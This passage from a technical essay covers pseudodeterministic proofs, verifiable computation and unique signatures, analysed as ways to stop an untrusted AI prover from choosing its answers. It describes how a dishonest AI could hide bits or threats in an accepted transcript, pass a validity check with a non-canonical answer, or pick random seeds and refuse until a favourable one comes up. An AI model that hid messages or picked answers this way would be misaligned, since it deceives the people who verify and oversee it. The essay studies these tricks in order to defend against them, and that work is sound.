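The game depends on V keeping its coin tosses secret. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any constant-round pseudodeterministic proof with secret coins can be replaced by one with public coins, but the known conversion needs a much more powerful prover. They left open whether graph isomorphism has a public-coin version whose prover can do little more than solve graph isomorphism.

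Their appendix describes another protocol for the same problem, in which V does not canonicalise. The prover sends the first isomorphism in dictionary order and proves, for each point in turn, that no isomorphism that agrees with it on the earlier points maps this point to a lower one. In the triangle, a prover who sends 132 would have to prove that no isomorphism maps 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. Since 123 does this, the prover again has to guess V's hidden choices.

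### The output and the messages

Canonical soundness constrains only V's output. The prover may still choose much of the transcript, which consists of all the messages it sends.

In the first graph protocol, the prover chooses φ, the generators, and every isomorphism it sends while proving that the group is complete. For the triangle, there are six choices of φ and 18 ordered pairs of automorphisms that generate the whole group. A prover that sends φ and one such pair can choose among 108 combinations, or about 6.75 bits, while V outputs 123 every time.

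If G₁ and G₂ each have 100 points and every possible link, all 100! ways of pairing up their points are isomorphisms. The prover can therefore encode about 525 bits in its choice of φ, enough for a 65-character message. Christiano's genie could encode a threat this way, and V would still accept φ and output the canonical isomorphism.

Whether this matters depends on who reads the messages. A program can run V on an isolated computer, delete the transcript and pass on only the output. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the verifier is a human who reads the prover's messages and is exposed to whatever the prover put in them. So is an engineer who later opens the logs to find out why a run failed.

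V also cannot convince other people by forwarding the transcript of the graph protocol, because the guessing game proves something only to a verifier who knows that its own coins stayed secret. Anyone else would have to trust V or question the prover themselves, and if they questioned the prover, it would choose the messages they receive too.

### Proofs with only one way to succeed

A stricter kind of proof limits the transcript as well. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) defines unambiguous interactive proofs, in which only one prover strategy succeeds. These proofs concern true-or-false statements and have a prescribed prover, a deterministic program that computes the message to send in each round. V always reaches the right verdict when it interacts with the prescribed prover. If a prover departs from the prescribed messages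 in any round, V rejects with probability at least 1 − ε over V's remaining coin tosses, even if the statement is true and the prover's other messages are all as prescribed.

The factors of 1,001 show the difference between a canonical output and an unambiguous proof. The earlier verifier accepts 7, 11 and 13 in any order, so six different messages lead to the output 7. If it also requires increasing order and a fixed format, it accepts exactly one message. Reingold and colleagues note that one-message unambiguous proofs with a deterministic verifier correspond to the class UP, the problems in which every true statement has exactly one proof that the verifier accepts.

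With more rounds, the accepted transcript can change from run to run, because the prescribed messages depend on V's coins. The prover still cannot choose it. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) states that, even if the prover is all-powerful, "there is at most one way for it to produce an accepting ...".

Reingold and colleagues give the guessing game for non-isomorphic graphs as an example. If the graphs are not isomorphic, V accepts only one answer to each challenge. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, are ambiguous by design. Their honest prover makes random choices, and many different messages can lead V to accept.

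An unambiguous proof does not by itself give a canonical answer. V can check the statement "14 is not a square modulo 17" using Euler's criterion, without any message from the prover, so the prover has nothing to vary. The same is true of "3 is not a square modulo 17". But the prover still chooses which of the eight true statements of this form to prove. Removing that choice requires an unambiguous proof of a different statement, that y is the canonical answer s(x).

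The protocol in Goldwasser and colleagues' appendix comes close to this. The prover has to send the first isomorphism in dictionary order, because any other would force it to defend a false claim in the guessing game. After that, each challenge has one right answer. If V also rejects any extra text, the prover can change almost nothing in a transcript that V accepts. The protocol with generators lacks this property, although both protocols have canonical soundness.

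Reingold and colleagues wanted unambiguity for efficiency. Suppose a prover must convince V of k statements, each with exactly one correct proof, written as a string of bits. Sending all k proofs would take too long. In a simplified version of their method, the prover first sends a checksum that records, for each position, whether the k proofs have an odd or even number of 1s there. V then asks for every proof's bits at a few random positions and compares them with the checksum.

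Suppose that one statement is false and the prover answers honestly about the other k − 1. Each of those has a unique proof, so subtracting their proofs from the checksum leaves a single fixed string. The prover has therefore committed to one supposed proof of the false statement before seeing V's questions. If the true statements had several proofs each, the prover could choose among them after seeing the questions, and the checksum would no longer commit it to anything. The full protocol also handles provers that cheat on many statements at once.

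Berger and colleagues reduced the communication this kind of batching needs. Their protocol starts from an unambiguous, public-coin proof with ℓ rounds and checks k statements at once. For a fixed ℓ, its communication grows with k only as a power of log k, while the protocol by Reingold and colleagues needs at least k bits.

Unambiguity is harder to strengthen than canonical soundness. If V repeats a pseudodeterministic proof and takes a majority vote, a dishonest prover has to succeed in more than half of the runs to defeat the vote. With an unambiguous proof, the prover only has to deviate from its prescribed messages in one run, and its chance of going undetected remains as high as ε however many runs V adds. Reingold and colleagues mention another way for V to reduce ε, with overhead roughly exponential in the number of rounds.

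Unambiguity also limits only the transcripts that V accepts. A prover can still send a threat in place of the prescribed message. V will almost certainly output ⊥, but the threat remains in the transcript. A system that relies on unambiguity to protect its readers must therefore delete rejected transcripts before anyone sees them.

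## Where the inference from algorithm to prover fails, and what repairs it

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a number that is not a square modulo 17 and confirms the reply with Euler's criterion. They also know that Lenstra's method, the pseudodeterministic algorithm that takes repeated square roots, always outputs 6. They might conclude that the reply must be 6. In general form, the argument is:

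1. A pseudodeterministic algorithm A exists for the task, and its canonical answer is s(x).
2. The AI's answer passed a validity check.
3. The AI obtained its answer by running A.
4. Therefore the answer is s(x), except with small probability.

The third line is easy to omit because anyone can confirm that the first two are true. But a prover that prefers 14 can send 14. The verifier computes 14² = 9, 14⁴ = 13 and 14⁸ = 16 modulo 17, and accepts. Lenstra's method exists and the answer passed the check, but the prover sent 14 instead of 6.

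The same can happen with any input that has two or more valid answers, since the prover can send one that differs from s(x). If the input has only one valid answer, the validity check alone rules out every other answer. So in either case, the existence of A doesn't further constrain the prover's answer unless something links that answer to A.

### Instructions that nobody checks

The person asking could tell the AI to use Lenstra's method, or to give the smallest non-square. An honest AI would then reply 6 or 3, respectively. A dishonest one can still reply 14, which passes Euler's criterion because the test checks only whether the number is a non-square, not whether it is the one requested.

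The AI might also show its working. If it reports the sequence 16, 4, 2, 14, a verifier that squares each number will find that 14² is 9, not 2. But the sequence 16, 13, 9, 14, which comes from always taking the larger root, would pass this check because every step is a correct square root. Written working limits the prover only as far as someone checks it, so the verifier has to check the rule about taking the smaller root as well as the arithmetic.

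### When the verifier can run the algorithm

The simplest repair is for the verifier to run A itself, output the result and ignore the prover. This meets the definition of a pseudodeterministic proof. A outputs s(x) with probability at least 2/3 whatever the prover sends, which gives both canonical completeness and canonical soundness. If A also reports correctly when an input has no valid answer, as Gat and Goldwasser require, standard soundness follows too.

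So every search problem with a pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithm has a pseudodeterministic proof. The mistake is to treat a validity checker as that proof.

This repair takes the verifier as long as running A, and the prover contributes nothing. Goemans and colleagues therefore call a pseudodeterministic proof non-trivial only if the verifier runs faster than a deterministic algorithm for the problem.

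The mistaken argument causes harm only when the verifier lacks the compute to run A. This is common because people often consult a stronger system when they cannot solve the problem themselves. For example, a simple algorithm for finding mathematical proofs tries every string of symbols, shortest first and in dictionary order within each length, and outputs the first string that a proof checker accepts. It is deterministic and gives one canonical proof for every theorem that has a proof. But with 64 symbols there are 2⁶⁰⁰ strings of just 100 characters, so nobody will ever run it on an interesting theorem, and its existence does not limit which proof an AI sends.

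### Comparing several servers

A verifier that cannot run A may be able to get others to run it, as the volunteer-computing platform BOINC does. A BOINC project sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the output if their results agree (Anderson 2019, *BOINC*). If they disagree, the project sends the job to a third computer and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit.

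If the job is Lenstra's method modulo 17, every honest computer returns 6. If a single dishonest computer returns 14, the results disagree and a third computer breaks the tie. Two dishonest computers that both return 14 can get it accepted. Suppose one cheater controls a fraction f of the computers, and the project picks computers at random and accepts a result once two of them return it. The chance that the project accepts 14 is then f² + 2f²(1 − f), which is about 0.03% if f is 1% and 2.8% if f is 10%.

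A stricter verifier could answer only when all the servers agree. It would then not accept 14 as long as one server is honest, but a single dishonest server could keep it from answering at all.

Running each job twice halves the available computing power. *SETI@home* (2025) reports this loss for a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The project later reduced the loss by checking computers with a good record only occasionally. Anderson writes that this approach can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious. But an error rate is an average over many jobs. A prover that cares about one answer could build a good record on a thousand other jobs and then cheat on that one, when the project is unlikely to check it.

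Comparison also works less well when honest results differ slightly because computers round decimal numbers in different ways. BOINC therefore lets projects accept results that agree within a tolerance, which gives dishonest servers back some freedom to choose what they return. A standard 64-bit number stores 52 bits after its leading digit, so if the project ignores differences below about one part in a million, or 2⁻²⁰, a dishonest server can choose roughly the last 32 bits of every number it returns. The project can avoid this by sending copies of a job only to computers that round in the same way and requiring an exact match.

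Even an exact match may not show that anyone ran A. Anderson points out that some programs, such as those that check whether numbers are prime, usually return the same answer, so volunteers could collect credit by always sending it. He suggests making the program output something that depends on its intermediate results. For Lenstra's method, the servers could report the roots 4 and 2 along with the final 6.

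### Settling a dispute between two servers

A client can also use intermediate results to find out which of two servers is lying. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) uses them in a method that gives the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

Suppose one server reports that Lenstra's method produces the sequence 16, 4, 2, 6, and another reports 16, 13, 9, 14. A referee looks for the first point where they differ, which is the number after 16. Both 4 and 13 are square roots of 16, but the rule is to take the smaller, so the referee rejects the second server's answer without checking the later steps.

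For longer programs, the referee can ask both servers for a short fingerprint of their state at the midpoint. If the fingerprints match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times finds one disputed step among a million, and the referee then runs only that step. Canetti and his co-authors built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

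*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. The referee finds the training step where two servers diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Honest servers must produce identical bits for this to work. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. On one type of processor, it made a one-billion-parameter Llama model 58% slower at producing output, and an older processor took more than three times as long as usual. At least two servers have to do the work, so the total cost is more than double that of a single ordinary run but, by their estimate, less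 than ten times as much.

If all the servers are dishonest, the referee can expose every server but one and accept the remaining server's wrong answer. So the client needs servers that are unlikely to collude, and two copies of the same AI model are a poor choice. The client must also know exactly which program the servers should run. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that existing protocols suit fully specified deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full. A request to find a new proof by any available means does not specify such a computation.

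### Proofs of execution

A verifier with only one prover can ask for a proof of execution, which is evidence that a stated program produced a stated output on a stated input. In 2011 Gat and Goldwasser considered having servers prove their outputs correct, but thought this would generally require interaction or non-standard assumptions. They preferred BOINC's approach of comparing answers.

Such proofs have since become practical for some AI models, although producing them still takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking a proof typically takes milliseconds to seconds. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

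*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reduces this to between 41 and 50 times for language models with around 30 billion parameters. On one graphics processor, the system proves 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds. A verifier can check the proof in 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

These figures imply that running the model takes about two seconds. Sable is meant for models whose weights are public, so a verifier with the same graphics processor could rerun the model much faster than it could check the proof. The proof helps a verifier that lacks that processor.

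Sable also requires a change to the model. The results of ordinary AI arithmetic depend on the hardware and the order of operations, so there is no single exact output for a proof to confirm. Solberg replaces it with whole-number arithmetic, which gives one exact output. On a standard text, the modified and original models have the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time.

These proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions, so they are arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. A verifier could instead rely on trusted hardware that attests to the program it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but the verifier must trust the hardware's manufacturer.

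### Which program the proof is about

A proof that an AI model produced an output does not show that the model followed A. Suppose the prompt tells the model to use Lenstra's method modulo 17, but its training has made it reply 14. If a company runs the model and proves the execution, the proof will be valid and the reply will still be 14. The proof prevents the company from substituting another model or editing the reply, but it does not correct the model's trained bias toward 14.

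If the AI is the untrusted party, the proof has to be about A, a program the verifier chose. The AI can run A as ordinary software and send the output with a proof of execution. It then cannot get 14 accepted, because Lenstra's method does not output 14 modulo 17.

The proof also has to cover the whole output. Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve and says that FlashProve accepts a reply as valid even if the server has cut it short. A server that could stop a 1,000-token reply after any token would have about 10 bits of selection freedom, even if it could not change any tokens.

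### Who tosses the coins

Lenstra's method gives the same answer for every sequence of coin tosses, but most pseudodeterministic algorithms do so only for nearly every sequence. If the prover supplies the tosses, a proof of execution shows only that some sequence leads to the answer, and the prover may have picked one of the rare sequences that give a different answer from the usual one.

Gat and Goldwasser's algorithm for finding a point where a polynomial is not zero shows how this could happen. For the polynomial x·y·(y − 1), with coordinates from 0 to 9, the canonical answer is (1, 2). The algorithm wrongly skips x = 1 only if every value of y it tests is 0 or 1, and a prover that controls the coins can make sure of that while running the algorithm exactly as written. By choosing how many values of x to skip this way, the prover can get any of the nine answers from (1, 2) to (9, 2), which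 is about 3.17 bits of selection freedom.

Generating the coins from a short random seed does not solve the problem if the prover picks the seed. With five random tests, the algorithm skips x = 1 with probability (2/10)⁵, or one in 3,125. An honest user might accept that risk, but a dishonest prover would need to try only about 3,125 seeds to find one that makes the algorithm skip x = 1. With twenty tests, it would need to try about a hundred trillion.

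The verifier should therefore choose the seed. In Sable, the seed comes from a number that the client supplies, and the proof covers the model's random choices as well as its calculations. The server can still refuse to answer if the seed leads to the wrong output for its purposes. Suppose the program draws random numbers until it finds a non-square modulo 17. About one seed in eight leads to 14. If the client sends a new seed after each refusal, a server trying to return 14 has to refuse about seven times before it can do so with a valid proof. The client can prevent this by resending the same seed.

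Here a pseudodeterministic algorithm does help against a dishonest prover. If the program is Lenstra's method, refusing gains the server nothing, because every seed leads to 6. With other pseudodeterministic algorithms, the server has to wait for a rare bad seed, and the verifier can make bad seeds as rare as it likes by repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer.

A seed chosen by one client may not convince anyone else, since the client and the server might have colluded. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) notes that someone who receives a random number from a remote party generally cannot tell whether that party made it up or prepared it in advance. The usual remedy is a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a random-looking output and a proof that anyone can check. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) defines these functions so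 that no two different outputs for the same input can both have valid proofs under one public key, even if the key's owner generated the key dishonestly. The owner might still try many keys before publishing one, so other people should add something unpredictable to the input after the owner has fixed the key.

### Turning 14 into 6

The verifier can also accept any valid answer and convert it into the canonical one. Lenstra's method needs a non-square to start and normally finds one at random, but the verifier can use the prover's answer instead.

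Suppose the prover sends 14. The verifier confirms that 14⁸ = 16 and then takes the three square roots, using powers of 14 to find them:

- Since 16 = 14⁸, one square root of 16 is 14⁴ = 13. The other is 17 − 13 = 4, and the verifier keeps 4.
- Since 4 = 14¹², one square root of 4 is 14⁶ = 15. The other is 2, and the verifier keeps 2.
- Since 2 = 14¹⁴, one square root of 2 is 14⁷ = 6. The other is 11, and the verifier outputs 6.

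Any of the other seven non-squares would also have led to 6. The prover sends the same 14 that defeated the validity checker, but its choice no longer affects the output. The verifier is deterministic, so its error probability is zero.

This canonicalisation works because the verifier can do the rest of Lenstra's method once it has a non-square. Getting the non-square from the prover saves the verifier very little work, since finding one at random takes only two tries on average. The prover saves it much more when the answer contains the hard part of the computation. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for matching two graphs, the prover supplies an isomorphism that the verifier may have no efficient way to find, and the verifier converts it into the canonical one.

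### Checking a sequence of roots

The prover can do more of the work by sending all three square roots, 4, 2 and 6. Starting from 16, the verifier treats each number as follows:

1. It squares the number and checks that the result equals the value it currently holds.
2. It replaces the current value with the number or with 17 minus the number, whichever is smaller.

At the end, it applies Euler's criterion to the value it holds. If any check fails, it outputs ⊥.

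| Prover sends | What the verifier finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 6 | 4² = 16, 2² = 4 and 6² = 2 | 6 |
| 13, 15, 11 | 13² = 16, so it keeps 4; 15² = 4, so it keeps 2; 11² = 2, so it keeps 6 | 6 |
| 13, 9, 14 | 13² = 16, so it keeps 4; but 9² = 13, not 4 | ⊥ |
| 4, 2, 14 | 14² = 9, not 2 | ⊥ |
| 4, 2 | 2⁸ = 1, so 2 is a square | ⊥ |

The output can only be 6. The number 16 has two square roots, 4 and 13, and the verifier holds 4 after the first step whichever one the prover sends. In the same way, it must hold 2 after the second step and 6 after the third. The verifier uses Euler's criterion to detect a prover that stops too early.

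The prover can send either root at each of the three steps, so the verifier accepts eight different messages. This gives the prover three bits of freedom in what it sends but, apart from refusal, no control over what the verifier outputs. If the verifier instead rejects any root larger than 8, it accepts only the message 4, 2, 6. That message directly proves that 6 is canonical, and the prover has no choice of which accepted message to send.

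Checking square roots also takes less computation than finding them. In Gat and Goldwasser's analysis, this kind of algorithm's running time grows with the fifth power of the prime's length. The checking time grows only with the cube, because each root takes one multiplication to check and the final test takes one exponentiation. A laptop can find the roots for a 2,048-bit prime anyway, so the saving matters little here. The same approach is more useful when the verifier can't find each step itself but can easily check it.

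### A proof that does not depend on the method

How the prover found an answer may not matter, as long as the answer is the canonical one. Suppose the canonical answer is the smallest non-square modulo 17, which is 3. The prover can send 3 along with square roots of the smaller numbers, giving 1 as a root of 1 and 6 as a root of 2. The verifier checks that 1² = 1 and 6² = 2 modulo 17, then uses Euler's criterion to confirm that 3 is a non-square. To get 14, another non-square, accepted, the prover would also need square roots of 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 and 12, but these numbers have no square roots modulo 17.

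A prover with a new and much faster method can use it without explaining it or proving that it followed any particular steps. This is an advantage over proving the execution of a slow program. However, it is difficult to find a canonical answer that has a short proof. When the answer is the smallest non-square, the proof needs a square root for every smaller number, so it is short only when the smallest non-square is small.

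Goemans and colleagues relate this repair to delegation, in which a strong computer carries out a calculation for a weaker one and proves the result. If a deterministic calculation produces s(x), a proof of its result also proves that the answer is canonical. The proof need not show that the prover carried out the steps. The delegation protocols they compare their work with require the verifier to run in roughly linear time, while their own verifier only has to take less time than solving the problem would.

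### An authority with a hidden trapdoor

In an example from Goemans and colleagues, an authority publishes a prime p and a generator g. Users can check that g is a generator, and they may know that a pseudodeterministic algorithm for finding one exists. The repairs matter because users don't know whether the authority used that algorithm, and parameters with a trapdoor would pass the same check.

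When p = 17, the eight non-squares are also the eight generators. Gat and Goldwasser note that this happens whenever p − 1 is a power of two. The authority could publish g = 6 with the roots 4, 2 and 6, and every user could check that g is canonical without trusting anyone else's coin tosses.

For primes of the form kq + 1, where q is a larger prime and k is small, users can canonicalise whatever generator the authority sends. If p = 29, then k = 4 and q = 7, and there are twelve generators, which gives the authority about 3.58 bits of freedom. A user who receives g follows steps from Gat and Goldwasser's algorithm:

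1. Compute g⁷, g¹⁴, g²¹ and g²⁸ modulo 29. For every generator, these are the numbers 1, 12, 17 and 28 in some order.
2. Choose the smallest one whose powers include all four numbers, which is 12.
3. Multiply it by 16, a number that the algorithm calculates from p alone. The result is 192, which is 18 modulo 29.

If the authority sends 2, the four powers are 12, 28, 17 and 1. If it sends 8, they are 17, 28, 12 and 1. The user ends with 18 in both cases, and 18 is itself a generator.

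This still leaves the authority free to choose p. Gat and Goldwasser also consider programs that output a prime and a generator together, but they require only that the same prime always comes with the same generator. Even if every user canonicalises g, an authority that can publish any 2,048-bit prime has about 2,036 bits of freedom in choosing p. Users could agree to take the first suitable prime above a starting point that the authority did not choose. A computer would find it quickly in practice, but nobody has proved that this search always finishes in polynomial time.

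## The same distinction in digital signatures

Cryptographers have separate words for the two guarantees. A signature scheme is deterministic if an honest signer, who runs the signing program as written, always gets the same signature for the same message. It is unique if the verifier accepts only one signature for each message and public key, even when the signer is dishonest.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a message. Producing a signature requires the secret key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. Signing is therefore a search problem. The input is a message and a public key, a valid answer is any signature that passes the check, and the signer is the prover.

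### Sixteen signatures on one message

A common scheme is ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a fixed point G to itself k times gives the point kG, and the scheme is secure only if nobody can feasibly work back from kG to k. There are n different multiples of G, where n is prime. To sign a message with the secret key d, the signer takes four steps:

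1. Convert the message into a number h with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, scrambled number.
2. Pick a secret number k between 1 and n − 1.
3. Compute kG and let r be its first coordinate, modulo n.
4. Compute s = (h + rd)/k modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

The public key is the point Q = dG. The verifier follows the procedure in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, and computes

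R = (h/s)G + (r/s)Q.

Because Q = dG, this equals ((h + rd)/s)G, which is kG. The verifier accepts if the first coordinate of R matches r. So the check succeeds for every k except the rare values that make r or s zero, which the standard rules out.

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough that every case can be listed. With G = (5, 1), n is 19. Suppose the secret key is d = 3, so Q = 3G = (10, 6), and the message gives h = 5. If the signer picks k = 2, then 2G = (6, 3), so r = 6 and s = (5 + 18)/2 = 2 modulo 19. The table shows the signatures for every value of k except 7 and 12, which make r zero.

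| k | Signature | k | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 18 | (5, 18) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | 17 | (6, 17) |
| 3 | (10, 18) | 16 | (10, 1) |
| 4 | (3, 13) | 15 | (3, 6) |
| 5 | (9, 14) | 14 | (9, 5) |
| 6 | (16, 12) | 13 | (16, 7) |
| 8 | (13, 15) | 11 | (13, 4) |
| 9 | (7, 5) | 10 | (7, 14) |

All sixteen signatures are valid for the same message under the same key, so the signer has four bits of freedom in choosing one. On a 256-bit curve, the signer has about 256 bits.

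Each row of the table contains two signatures with the same r, and their values of s add up to 19. A verifier could accept only the smaller s, which would be similar to the rule about square roots in Lenstra's method. This would leave eight signatures, or three bits. On the 256-bit curve, it would remove one of the 256 bits.

### An honest rule for choosing k

Signers have their own reasons to choose k carefully. Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, warns that attackers may be able to exploit even a slight bias in the choice. Smartcards and other small devices often lack a good source of randomness, and automatic tests cannot reliably tell a good source from a bad one.

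Pornin's solution, RFC 6979, computes k from the secret key and the hashed message. The signer feeds both into HMAC, a hash function that takes a key, and reads a candidate for k from the result. If the candidate is not between 1 and n − 1, the signer generates another. In Pornin's worked example, which signs the word "sample" on a 163-bit curve, the first two candidates are too large, so the signer uses the third.

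An honest signer who follows this rule produces the same signature every time they sign the same message. Developers can test their programs against published examples, and someone who signs the same file twice can spot the duplicate. NIST has adopted the method and writes that deterministic schemes "return a unique signature". This is true of the signing program, but the verifier still accepts all the other valid signatures for the same message.

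Suppose the rule gives k = 2 in the small example, so the honest signature is (6, 2). A dishonest signer can choose k = 9 and send (7, 5). The verifier divides modulo 19 to get h/s = 1 and r/s = 9, and computes G + 9Q = 28G = 9G = (7, 6). The first coordinate equals r = 7, so the signature passes.

### Why the verifier cannot check the rule

RFC 6979 determines one canonical signature for each message and public key, because the public key fixes the secret key. But recomputing the nonce k requires the secret key, which the signer cannot share without letting the verifier forge signatures. The verifier therefore cannot use the simplest repair for other search problems, which was to run the honest algorithm itself.

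The verifier also can't tell from a signature whether the signer followed the rule, because the rule's values of k look random to anyone without the secret key. Pornin requires this because the signatures would otherwise be insecure.

Asking for a second signature on the same message is only a partial test. If the two signatures differ, the signer broke the rule at least once, but a signer whose signatures match may still have used a different rule. Pornin lists several variants, including one that uses a second hash function to derive k. A signer who uses that variant produces the same signature each time, but it differs from the one RFC 6979 prescribes.

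In principle, the signer could add a zero-knowledge proof that k came from the rule, which would be a proof of execution that keeps the secret key hidden. Ordinary ECDSA verifiers do not require one, and Pornin counts it as an advantage that they need no changes and no information about the rule.

A verifier that required canonical signatures would reject many honest signers. The standard ECDSA library in the Go programming language is designed to mix in fresh randomness. ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, has a deterministic and a randomised version, and Arm's *Module Lattice-based signatures* explains that verification does not distinguish between them. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) recommends the randomised version as the safer default, partly because it protects better against attackers who tamper with the signing hardware.

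### An equation with one solution

BLS signatures remove the choice in the verification step. The scheme uses two groups of points, each with the same prime number n of elements and generated by the points P₁ and P₂. It also uses a pairing, a function e that takes one point from each group and satisfies

e(aP₁, bP₂) = gᵃᵇ, where g = e(P₁, P₂).

Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *BLS Signatures*, specify the steps. The signer has a secret key d and publishes Q = dP₂. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a point H in the first group and computes S = dH. The verifier accepts a signature S if

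e(S, P₂) = e(H, Q).

The honest signature passes because both sides equal e(H, P₂) raised to the power d. No other signature passes. Every point S in the first group equals tP₁ for exactly one t between 0 and n − 1, so the left side of the equation is gᵗ. The pairing is non-degenerate, so g is not 1, and because n is prime, the powers g⁰, g¹, …, gⁿ⁻¹ are all different. The message and the public key determine the right side, so only one t can match it.

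With n = 19, d = 3 and H = 5P₁, the right side is g¹⁵. The verifier accepts 15P₁ and rejects the other 18 points. The ECDSA signer, with a group of the same size, had sixteen valid signatures.

This argument holds however much computing power the signer has. Even a signer who ignores the signing program or can break the whole scheme cannot find a second solution, because none exists. The verifier therefore only needs to check validity to ensure canonical soundness.

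The verifier must confirm that S belongs to the right group. The full curve contains other points, and Boneh and colleagues warn that skipping this check can allow forgeries or extra signatures on a message that already has one. They list two implementations that seem to omit it. The verifier must also reject the public key for d = 0. Under that key each message still has exactly one valid signature, but all messages share it, so a signer could later lie about which message they signed.

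The pairings make verification slower. Boneh and colleagues estimate that a laptop takes 2,700 microseconds to verify a BLS signature and 79 to verify an ECDSA signature of similar security. Signing takes 370 microseconds with BLS and 37 with ECDSA. However, BLS signatures are shorter, at 48 bytes against 64, and a verifier can check many of them together once they are combined.

### When the signer chooses the key

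The BLS equation has one solution for any public key that passes the checks, even if a dishonest signer chose the key. In some other schemes, signatures are unique only if the signer generated the key properly. RFC 9381, *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, specifies functions that produce a proof with each output, and it gives the two cases different names.

Full uniqueness means that no adversary can feasibly find two proofs that the verifier accepts for different outputs on the same input, even if the adversary chooses the public key and the input. Trusted uniqueness guarantees this only if the specified key-generation program produced the key. The adversary may know the secret key but cannot choose it.

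One of their two constructions uses the RSA cryptosystem and has only trusted uniqueness. In simplified form, the public key is a pair of numbers N and e, and the input determines a number m. The proof is a number π whose e-th power leaves remainder m after division by N. The output is a hash of π.

Suppose m = 8 and e = 3. With the properly chosen N = 55, the only proof is π = 2. A dishonest prover could publish N = 77 instead. Then 2, 46 and 57 are all valid proofs, because the cube of each leaves remainder 8 when divided by 77. The verifier would accept three different outputs, which gives the prover about 1.58 bits of selection freedom.

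The problem is that 77 = 7 × 11 and 3 divides 7 − 1. The rules for RSA keys forbid this combination, but a verifier who sees only a very large N generally cannot factor it to check. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the prover could add a zero-knowledge proof that the key has the right form.

The other construction uses elliptic curves and has full uniqueness if the verifier gets the curve and its base point from a trusted source rather than the prover. This guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. The RSA version's trusted uniqueness holds regardless of the prover's computing power, so each construction depends on an assumption that the other avoids.

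Full uniqueness applies to the output but not to the proof. In the elliptic-curve version, the prover uses a secret number k to build the proof, much as in ECDSA, and a different k gives a different valid proof of the same output. The prover can therefore still choose between messages even though the output is canonical, as in the protocol for matching graphs.

Uniqueness does not stop a prover from trying many keys, so the input should include something unpredictable. Goldberg and colleagues describe a property that makes the output for such an input look uniformly random, however the prover made the key. The elliptic-curve version has this property if the verifier also validates the key.

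These guarantees matter for blockchains that use verifiable random functions to select voting committees. Schorn (2023), in *Rigging the Vote*, reports an implementation oversight that broke uniqueness and could have let someone rig such a vote.

### When someone else replaces the signing program

*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) studies attackers who secretly replace the software that an honest signer uses to sign with their key, for example through malware. The attacker aims to learn enough from the altered program's signatures to forge new ones.

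They prove that unique signatures resist this attack under two conditions. The key must come from an honest key-generation program, and the altered program's signatures must almost always pass verification, whatever the message. Since each message has only one valid signature, the altered program then has to output the same signature as the original program. The attacker therefore learns only what the original program would have revealed.

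The theorem allows for small errors. An altered signature can differ from the honest one only if the honest one fails to verify, the altered one fails to verify, or uniqueness fails. If each of these has a probability of at most one in a trillion, the chance of any difference over 10,000 signatures is at most three in a hundred million.

The second condition is demanding because it covers every message. A program could behave correctly except on one message that only the attacker knows, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the exception. Ateniese and colleagues show that no signature scheme with many possible messages withstands such programs if the attacker can choose which messages get signed. Unique signatures still give protection if the attacker sees only signatures on random messages.

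Determinism does not offer the same protection. Ateniese and colleagues prove that a broad class of randomised schemes is insecure against replaced programs, even when signing uses only one random bit. They add that their attacks also work on some deterministic schemes, such as those that replace the random choices with a fixed rule. RFC 6979 specifies such a rule. The rule constrains the original program, but the attacker has replaced that program, and the verifier cannot detect the change.

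Another defence is to place a trusted filter between the program and the outside world. The filter checks each signature and replaces it with a random valid signature on the same message, which removes the program's choice without making the output canonical. This works only for schemes that allow replacement without the secret key. If a signature fails the check, the filter shuts down permanently. Ateniese and colleagues prove that a filter that leaves valid signatures valid cannot guarantee security without this shutdown. Otherwise, the program could fail repeatedly and choose when to do so.

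### Equations that someone designed

RFC 6979 corresponds to a pseudodeterministic algorithm, since both fix the output of an honest run and leave the verifier's test unchanged. BLS corresponds to a pseudodeterministic proof, because the verifier accepts only one signature on a given message. A BLS signer can still choose which message to sign. If the message is an answer to a question with many valid answers, the uniqueness of the signature does not limit which answer the signer chooses.

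Signatures differ from an AI prover's answers in how they can be made unique. The designers of a signature scheme choose its verification equation, and they can pick one with a single solution because nobody needs the signature to have a particular value. Someone who wants a short route, a large clique or a proof of a theorem starts with a problem that already has many valid answers. They can add a condition that only one answer meets, such as being first in dictionary order, but then they need an efficient way to check that condition.

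## What consistent answers from an AI model show

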